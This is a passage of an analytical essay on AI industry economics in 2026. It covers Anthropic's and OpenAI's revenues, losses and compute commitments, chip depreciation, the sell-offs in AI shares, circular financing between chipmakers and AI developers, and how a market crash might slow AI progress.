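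Both sides could be right, because a chip can stay busy without earning back its price. In the Sequoia article, Cahn noted that Nvidia's B100 would offer 2.5 times the performance of the H100 at a 25% higher price, which halves the cost of each unit of computing. An H100's owner might then have to cut its rental price by about half to compete, but would still keep the chip running as long as the rent covered electricity and upkeep. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence that the original purchase was a good one, and rental prices are better evidence.

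In late 2026 they mostly favour the hyperscalers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Buyers that need compute this badly will take old chips. But a shortage makes almost any chip look like a good investment, and TechCrunch had reported falling chip prices only that summer. If demand for computing weakened, owners would probably switch off their oldest and least efficient chips first, and the three-year figure would look more realistic.

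### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Both developers are growing quickly, but their finances look very different. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its share listing, and OpenAI's come mostly from press reports of what it told investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
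| Operating loss, third quarter | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Cash and similar funds, end of September | 146.6, including a credit line | more than 130 |
| Compute commitments to 2030 | 451.6 | about 750 |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Most of the change came from the expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its net losses are much larger but mean less than they seem to, because $34 billion of its $42 billion loss for 2025 was an accounting charge, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion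 in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine. In October it reported a run-rate of about $50 billion, a month after telling investors it was about $70 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). By the end of November the run-rate had barely grown and was about 20% below the company's forecast. OpenAI will not say how it calculates the figure. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year.

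Ed Zitron, a writer, publicist and longtime critic of AI companies' finances, argues that they can't become profitable by growing, as ordinary software companies do, because each new user adds to their computing costs. He obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

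Zitron's argument fits OpenAI fairly well, since its losses kept growing in the third quarter even as sales jumped, though they shrank relative to revenue. The argument fits Anthropic badly because, although computing costs rise with use, Anthropic's revenue has risen much faster. In late 2025, Anthropic took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure; by the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08.

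The optimists' forecasts have also held up better than many people expected. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from early sales and suggested that one company could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. No AI developer had reached that level by then, but Anthropic was close in October.

Amodei has used the same kind of extrapolation to warn against ordering too many data centres. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a pace that would take it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But a developer has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. He said nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it ordered enough for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, or if the forecast growth came a year late.

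Anthropic has been more careful than that, but its commitments to 2030 still average a little over $100 billion a year, about a third more than its current run-rate. Tully found that 70% by value of its largest compute deals, which total $630 billion, are "non-cancellable". But it has its cash and the $81 billion it raised by selling shares in November, so it could probably survive a bad year.

OpenAI is more exposed. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts its commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. That is around $180 billion a year, more than three and a half times its annualized revenue. Its cash would last nearly three years at this year's rate of loss, but it would run out sooner if its bills grew as planned and its revenue didn't.

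### Do customers get their money's worth?

Revenue on this scale can last only if AI saves or earns its buyers more than they pay for it. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs doubted in 2024 that it would, asking "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" (quoted in Willison 2024). He argued that earlier technologies had replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones, whereas AI was an extremely costly way to replace low-wage work. His objection is weaker now, because AI's best-selling use has turned out to be programming, which is neither low-paid nor simple.

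In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that companies could profitably automate just under a quarter of that, or 4.6% of all work, within ten years. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at about 14%. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6% share gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade.

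In an economy of about $31 trillion, this is worth some $200 billion a year, and AI companies could collect only part of it. If Acemoglu is right, American customers could support only a fraction of the $600 billion a year in the payback example. But his inputs come from studies of early chatbots and similar tools, before agents could take on long tasks. With three times as much automated work and twice the saving, his method gives a gain of 4%, or over $1.2 trillion a year. The method is sensible, but the result depends almost entirely on how capable one expects AI to become.

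Other economists have worked backwards from the spending and found that if companies expect merely to break even on their AI investment, they must expect productivity to rise soon by a factor of about 2.7. This is a good measure of how much optimism the investment requires, but it is not evidence that the optimism is justified, because companies can be wrong or can build mainly out of fear of being late.

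Direct evidence from businesses is limited. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's NANDA project, reported the most famous figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Only 5% of organisations had put a specialised AI tool into regular use with a measurable effect, but only about 20% had got as far as a pilot, so roughly one pilot in four succeeded. About 40% of organisations had put general chatbots to use. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the study looked for results within about six months, which is early for a large company changing how it works.

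A larger survey with fewer problems found something similar. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. Most of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

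Anthropic's customer figures are more encouraging. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Such growth suggests that customers find the products useful, but they may be spending ahead of results, as the AI companies themselves are. Programmers could also use AI heavily without it having much effect on most other firms.

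### How slower progress would change profits

Sales responded quickly to model quality in two recent quarters. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, while Google's newest model was gaining users. Anthropic's growth had slowed a few months earlier, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this largely on Anthropic's models losing ground to rivals. He expected growth to pick up, and the October run-rate suggests that it did.

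These setbacks each affected one developer while others were still improving. If progress slowed across the industry, unhappy customers would have nowhere better to go, so revenue might hold up fairly well at first, but growth would suffer. Cahn attributes the renewed surge of investment in 2026 to agents that can handle long tasks, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who gave AI more work as it became able to do more. Without new abilities, they would have fewer reasons to keep expanding their use. Anthropic warns investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion, about half the valuation its bankers were expecting.

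Slower progress would also give cheap open models time to catch up. Price cuts have hurt Anthropic only a little so far, taking about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, but it still has better models to sell at higher prices.

Slower progress could also help developers by giving each model more time to earn back its research spending. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and the products around it brought in about $6 billion during their four months as OpenAI's leading models, and cost about $3 billion to run. The remaining $3 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. If the same models had stayed in front for a year, they would have earned about $9 billion after running costs, more than enough to cover the research. But if competition had halved the price,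 revenue would only have covered running costs, however long the models lasted. A slowdown therefore helps developers only if prices fall more slowly than models now become outdated, or if running costs fall along with prices.

Contracts also limit how much a developer saves by slowing down. If it stops training larger models, it still has to pay for the capacity it has reserved. If it and its rivals all switch that capacity to inference, the surplus would push down market prices and make their long-term contracts look expensive. New companies could then rent computing cheaply.

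Slower progress would give customers more time to adopt AI. A company that spends a year adapting its procedures to one model is more likely to succeed if that model is not obsolete by the time it finishes. In *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, Cahn noted that large companies were struggling to build AI into their work by themselves. He predicted that AGI would arrive later than Silicon Valley had hoped while adoption kept rising, and he expected fading hype to have "little impact on fundamentals". But he also saw that delay could leave the hyperscalers' equipment outdated before the demand arrived.

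Suppose a slowdown cut the two developers' revenue growth to 30% a year, which is still fast for a software company. Starting from $131 billion, they would take in about $1.5 trillion over five years. That is roughly what the data centres in Cahn's calculation cost to build, and half of what he thinks they need to earn. The whole industry, starting from $200 billion, would take in about $2.4 trillion. If the chips lasted only three years, the totals over that time would be about $680 billion and $1 trillion.

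## What has made AI shares fall so far, and how could a fall become a crash?

If Marcus is right that prices will drop once investors notice the limits of scaling, AI shares should fall on news of slower progress. They have fallen sharply several times since the first slowdown reports in November 2024, but usually on other news. The table lists the main episodes, plus the tariff shock of April 2025, which hit AI shares hard but was unrelated to AI. The Nasdaq Composite is an index of US-listed shares, dominated by technology companies.

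| Episode | Size of the fall | Causes reported at the time | News of slower AI progress? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nasdaq down 3% in a week | Fewer interest rate cuts expected | Yes | New high by early December |
| January 2025 | Nvidia down 17% and Nasdaq down 3% in a day | DeepSeek's cheap model | No | Nasdaq within a month, Nvidia by June |
| April 2025 | Nasdaq down 13% in four trading days | US tariffs | No | Early May |
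| August 2025 | S&P 500 lost $1 trillion, about 2% | GPT-5, the MIT report, interest rates | Partly | Within days |
| October and November 2026 | Nasdaq down 18% from its record | Financing, Nvidia, interest rates, midterm elections | Little | About a third by 4 December |

Journalists and analysts suggested these causes at the time, and they may have been wrong. On 20 November 2026, for example, Nvidia fell 14%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked the fall to reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026) linked it to worries about Nvidia's future without its chief executive. Both explanations are plausible, and there is no way to test what would have happened without one of them. The order of events and the differences in how far each share fell are more informative.

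The timing of events in November 2024 doesn't support Marcus. The Information published its report about Orion, the clearest evidence yet of a pretraining slowdown, on a Saturday, and the Nasdaq closed at a record on the Monday. The index fell later that week, after the chair of the Federal Reserve said there was no hurry to cut interest rates.

### DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but was still startlingly low.

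Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia's customers had ordered far too many. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The delay is odd, because R1 had been out for a week and DeepSeek had published the V3 figure a month before the fall. The main change over the weekend was that many more people had heard of DeepSeek.

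Nadella's reply was a social media post about the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power found so many new uses. For AI, the paradox holds only if demand is sensitive enough to price. Suppose better software cuts the chips needed for each answer to a tenth, and the price falls in proportion. Chip use then changes by a factor of

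10^(e − 1)

where e is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly use responds to price. If e is 1.2, customers ask for about 16 times as many answers and chip use rises by 58%. If e is 0.8, they ask for about six times as many and chip use falls by 37%.

Chip spending rose after the sell-off. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced capex of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025, well above their 2024 spending. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since risen from $39 billion to $115.8 billion. This rules out the simplest version of the fear, that cheaper models would make chip spending fall, but it is only weak evidence for Jevons. Alphabet and Amazon set their budgets before cheaper models could have changed demand, and reasoning models and agents were also increasing the computing needed for each task.

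R1 was also the opposite of a capability slowdown, because a small company had caught up with a leading one in about four months. The episode therefore supports Marcus's claims about convergence and price competition much better than his claim about scaling.

### August 2025

The fall in AI shares in August 2025 began around the time of Altman's bubble remark and the first press coverage of MIT's 95% figure. It ended on 22 August, when the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at a rate cut. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Marcus blamed GPT-5 "above all" for the fall, but the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, kept rising after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and reached a record a week later.

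The MIT report is therefore a more likely cause of the fall than GPT-5, and interest rates probably mattered at least as much as either. GPT-5 may still have contributed by making investors more willing to believe the MIT figure. The fall was too small and brief to provide much evidence.

### The fall of late 2026

The latest fall is much larger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on 5 November, 11.9% below its October record, which implies a record of about 27,600.

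| Friday | Nasdaq close | Change over the week | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 24,579 | | 11% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | +2.3% | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −10.0% | 18% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | +6.7% | 13% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | +0.2% | 12% |

Share prices began to slip before the events that dominated the November headlines. Nvidia peaked on 6 October, and the Nasdaq lost 2.1% on 16 October as big technology companies fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026).

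Stanciuc connects the 5.5% fall on 5 November to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. But shares soared the day after the vote and fell only the day after that. The pattern of losses fits this explanation better than the timing does. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, lost 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and the power equipment maker GE Vernova 7.5%, while the four hyperscalers lost only 2% to 4%. We would expect roughly these losses if investors feared that companies would build fewer data centres, rather than that AI would be less useful.

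Higher interest rates can help explain why AI shares were vulnerable, but not why they fell on three of their worst days, 5 November, 20 November and 4 December. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4% and $61 at 5%, so higher rates reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached about 5.14% in mid-November, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. But yields fell on all three of those days as investors moved money into bonds.

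Nvidia's leadership crisis explains more of the timing. Huang resigned on 12 November for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quotes Thomas Hayes, who runs the investment firm Great Hill Capital, calling the resignation "a short-term death blow to the industry" because Nvidia's financing of its customers was now over. Nvidia then reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but its shares still fell 23% in the week. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025, according to Hays Post's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). Even so, The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008.

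Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in the middle of this, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above its expected range, and raising a record $81.3 billion. On 19 November the shares closed at $97.17, up 17% on a day when the Nasdaq fell more than 2%. The next day they fell 8.5%, to around $89. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the 19 November close. Both figures are based on about 18 billion shares, including employees' stock options and restricted shares, and would be lower if they counted only shares already issued.

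The closest thing to news of slower progress came on 4 December, with reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled after a muted response to GPT-6.2. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave also fell sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). All four depend on OpenAI as a customer. Anthropic rose more than 4% to a new high, while the main index of chip shares lost 6.4%, the Chinese business site 每经网 reported. A general slowdown should have hurt Anthropic too, so investors seem to have concluded that OpenAI was losing to its rivals. Other bad news, including Nvidia's late quarterly report and a surprise fall in US employment, makes the day's falls harder to interpret.

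Measured AI progress was fast throughout the fall in AI shares. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, and METR published its latest time horizon estimates on 20 November, the day the Nasdaq lost 5.3%.

### Has the bubble popped?

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* on 16 November, "Looks like the bubble has finally popped." His reasons were the likely end of Nvidia's financing, the developers' lack of a lasting technical lead, their weak profits and the midterms, but not slower progress. Three days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he had conceded that AI might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That claim is more defensible than "scaling has run out", but it is also harder to test.

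The Nasdaq fell 10% in the five days to 20 November, but by 4 December it was only about 4% below its level before he wrote. He also expected Anthropic to have difficulty selling shares in such a market, but it had none. In August 2025 he had told Lichtenberg that "we are off the cliff", but the Nasdaq is now about 12% higher than it was then. A fall in prices can't show whether there was a bubble, because that depends on companies' future profits.

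The technology analyst Dan Ives, a prominent bull, called the November selling "panic driven" and blamed a "perfect storm" of the elections, Nvidia and interest rates. He advised against selling, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, an investment firm, saw a more lasting change, with slower data centre construction and fewer sources of funding. He thought slower spending could prolong the boom by leaving the hyperscalers with more cash.

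Professional investors have been split for some time over whether AI shares are in a bubble. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said they were and 38% said they were not. The Nasdaq has since risen only about 7%, which doesn't clearly support either view. Of the last 15 market corrections (falls of at least 10%) since 1983, five became bear markets (falls of at least 20%), according to Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade, whose remarks 凤凰网 reported.

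### How losses could spread

A fall in share prices becomes a crash when it cuts off the money that AI companies need to pay one another, and circular financing makes that more likely. For example, a chip supplier might invest $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier has spent only $2.5 billion on net, but it reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns a stake in the developer. If investors value the supplier at 20 times its profits, the deal could add as much as $150 billion to its market value. If the developer then runs short of money, the supplier loses its stake and the next order at the same time, and its market value could fall by 20 times the lost profit.

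The real arrangements are more tangled:

- **Nvidia and OpenAI.** In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed its chips. The plan was not binding, and Nvidia put in about $30 billion in early 2026 instead.
- **AMD and OpenAI.** AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it buys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of them $600. At the mid-November price of $534, the full grant would be worth about $85 billion.
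- **Oracle and OpenAI.** Oracle borrows to build data centres, fills them largely with Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI under a contract worth some $300 billion.
- **CoreWeave and Nvidia.** Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, sells it chips and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to others. OpenAI is also one of CoreWeave's big customers.

OpenAI is involved in all four, directly or as a customer. If it missed its payments, Oracle and CoreWeave would still owe their lenders, and both would order fewer chips. Lenders might then demand stricter terms from every similar borrower. AMD's deal also creates its own feedback loop, because a lower AMD share price leaves OpenAI with less money to spend on AMD's chips.

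Circular financing can be legitimate. Carmakers lend to their customers too, and the arrangement works if final users pay enough for the product. But it hides weak demand for a while, and it depends on a supplier willing to keep investing. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

Hyperscalers are much stronger borrowers. If the interest rate on the $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing by October rose by three percentage points, the extra cost would be about $20 billion a year, small beside the trillion dollars of operating cash flow that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027. The danger is that they stop building. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JPMorgan estimate that the hyperscalers' cash and the market for high-quality bonds could probably cover the funding of around $700 billion that data centres need in 2026,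 but that the $1.4 trillion or more needed in 2030 would exceed what markets can now supply. On those figures, the boom can continue as planned only if lenders become willing to lend more.

Official warnings have become sharper as debt has replaced profits as a source of funding for AI. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt, but that reassurance is now out of date. The European Central Bank's November 2026 review, which Croucher summarises, found that free cash flow had turned negative at most US hyperscalers and that some of the debt was off their balance sheets. The review warned that overbuilding could cause losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy, though it found that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly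 kept pace with expectations. That month, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters.

Falling share prices could also hurt the economy by making households spend less. Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion of value in the week to 20 November. Economists often estimate that people spend two to four cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. If the losses persisted and all fell on Americans, spending would drop by $80 billion to $160 billion. That is at most about 0.5% of the US economy, so the fall would have to be far larger to cause a recession this way.

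### Railways and telecoms

Optimists often reply that earlier manias left something useful behind. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the country kept the lines. American telecom companies spent heavily on networks in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up with the capacity. Internet traffic grew throughout the telecom crash, which shows that investors can lose nearly everything on a technology even while it is improving and spreading quickly.

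Cahn thinks the comparison with railways is too favourable to AI. The owner of the only railway between two cities can charge a good price, but the owner of a data centre full of Nvidia chips competes with everyone else who has one. Chips also lose value much faster than track, because a better one arrives every year or two. He is right about most of the AI spending if other companies put as large a share into servers and networking gear as Alphabet does. The rest goes on longer-lived assets, mainly buildings and power systems, which a later owner could use for newer chips.

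AI looks healthier than telecoms did in one respect. Most of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s was carrying no traffic when the crash came, whereas AI companies are paying extra for short-term access to computing power. A chip that runs at full capacity for three years before a bust will have earned some money, unlike the unused cable.

### What a bust would do to AI progress

Less money would eventually mean less computing power, and some forecasters expect that to slow AI progress considerably. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that growth in spending was giving AI a one-time burst of progress this decade, after which progress would be much slower. On that view, a crash would bring the slowdown forward.

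Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker tried to estimate the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that better algorithms come from research that needs computing power, and derive from this that time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth. Under OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

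By the same rule, halving the growth rate of compute would stretch the doubling time in METR's latest figures from 3.6 months to 7.2. Going from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) at 50% reliability would then take around 19 months instead of nine or ten.

That result depends on algorithms needing ever more compute, and the model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own research. McCandlish, however, expects that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs. If he is right, a bust would delay AI by much less.

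The effect would also take time to appear. Companies order data centres a year or two ahead, so new capacity would keep arriving after the money ran out, and installed chips would still work. A developer with spare cash, such as Anthropic after its IPO, could also rent cheap computing for research.
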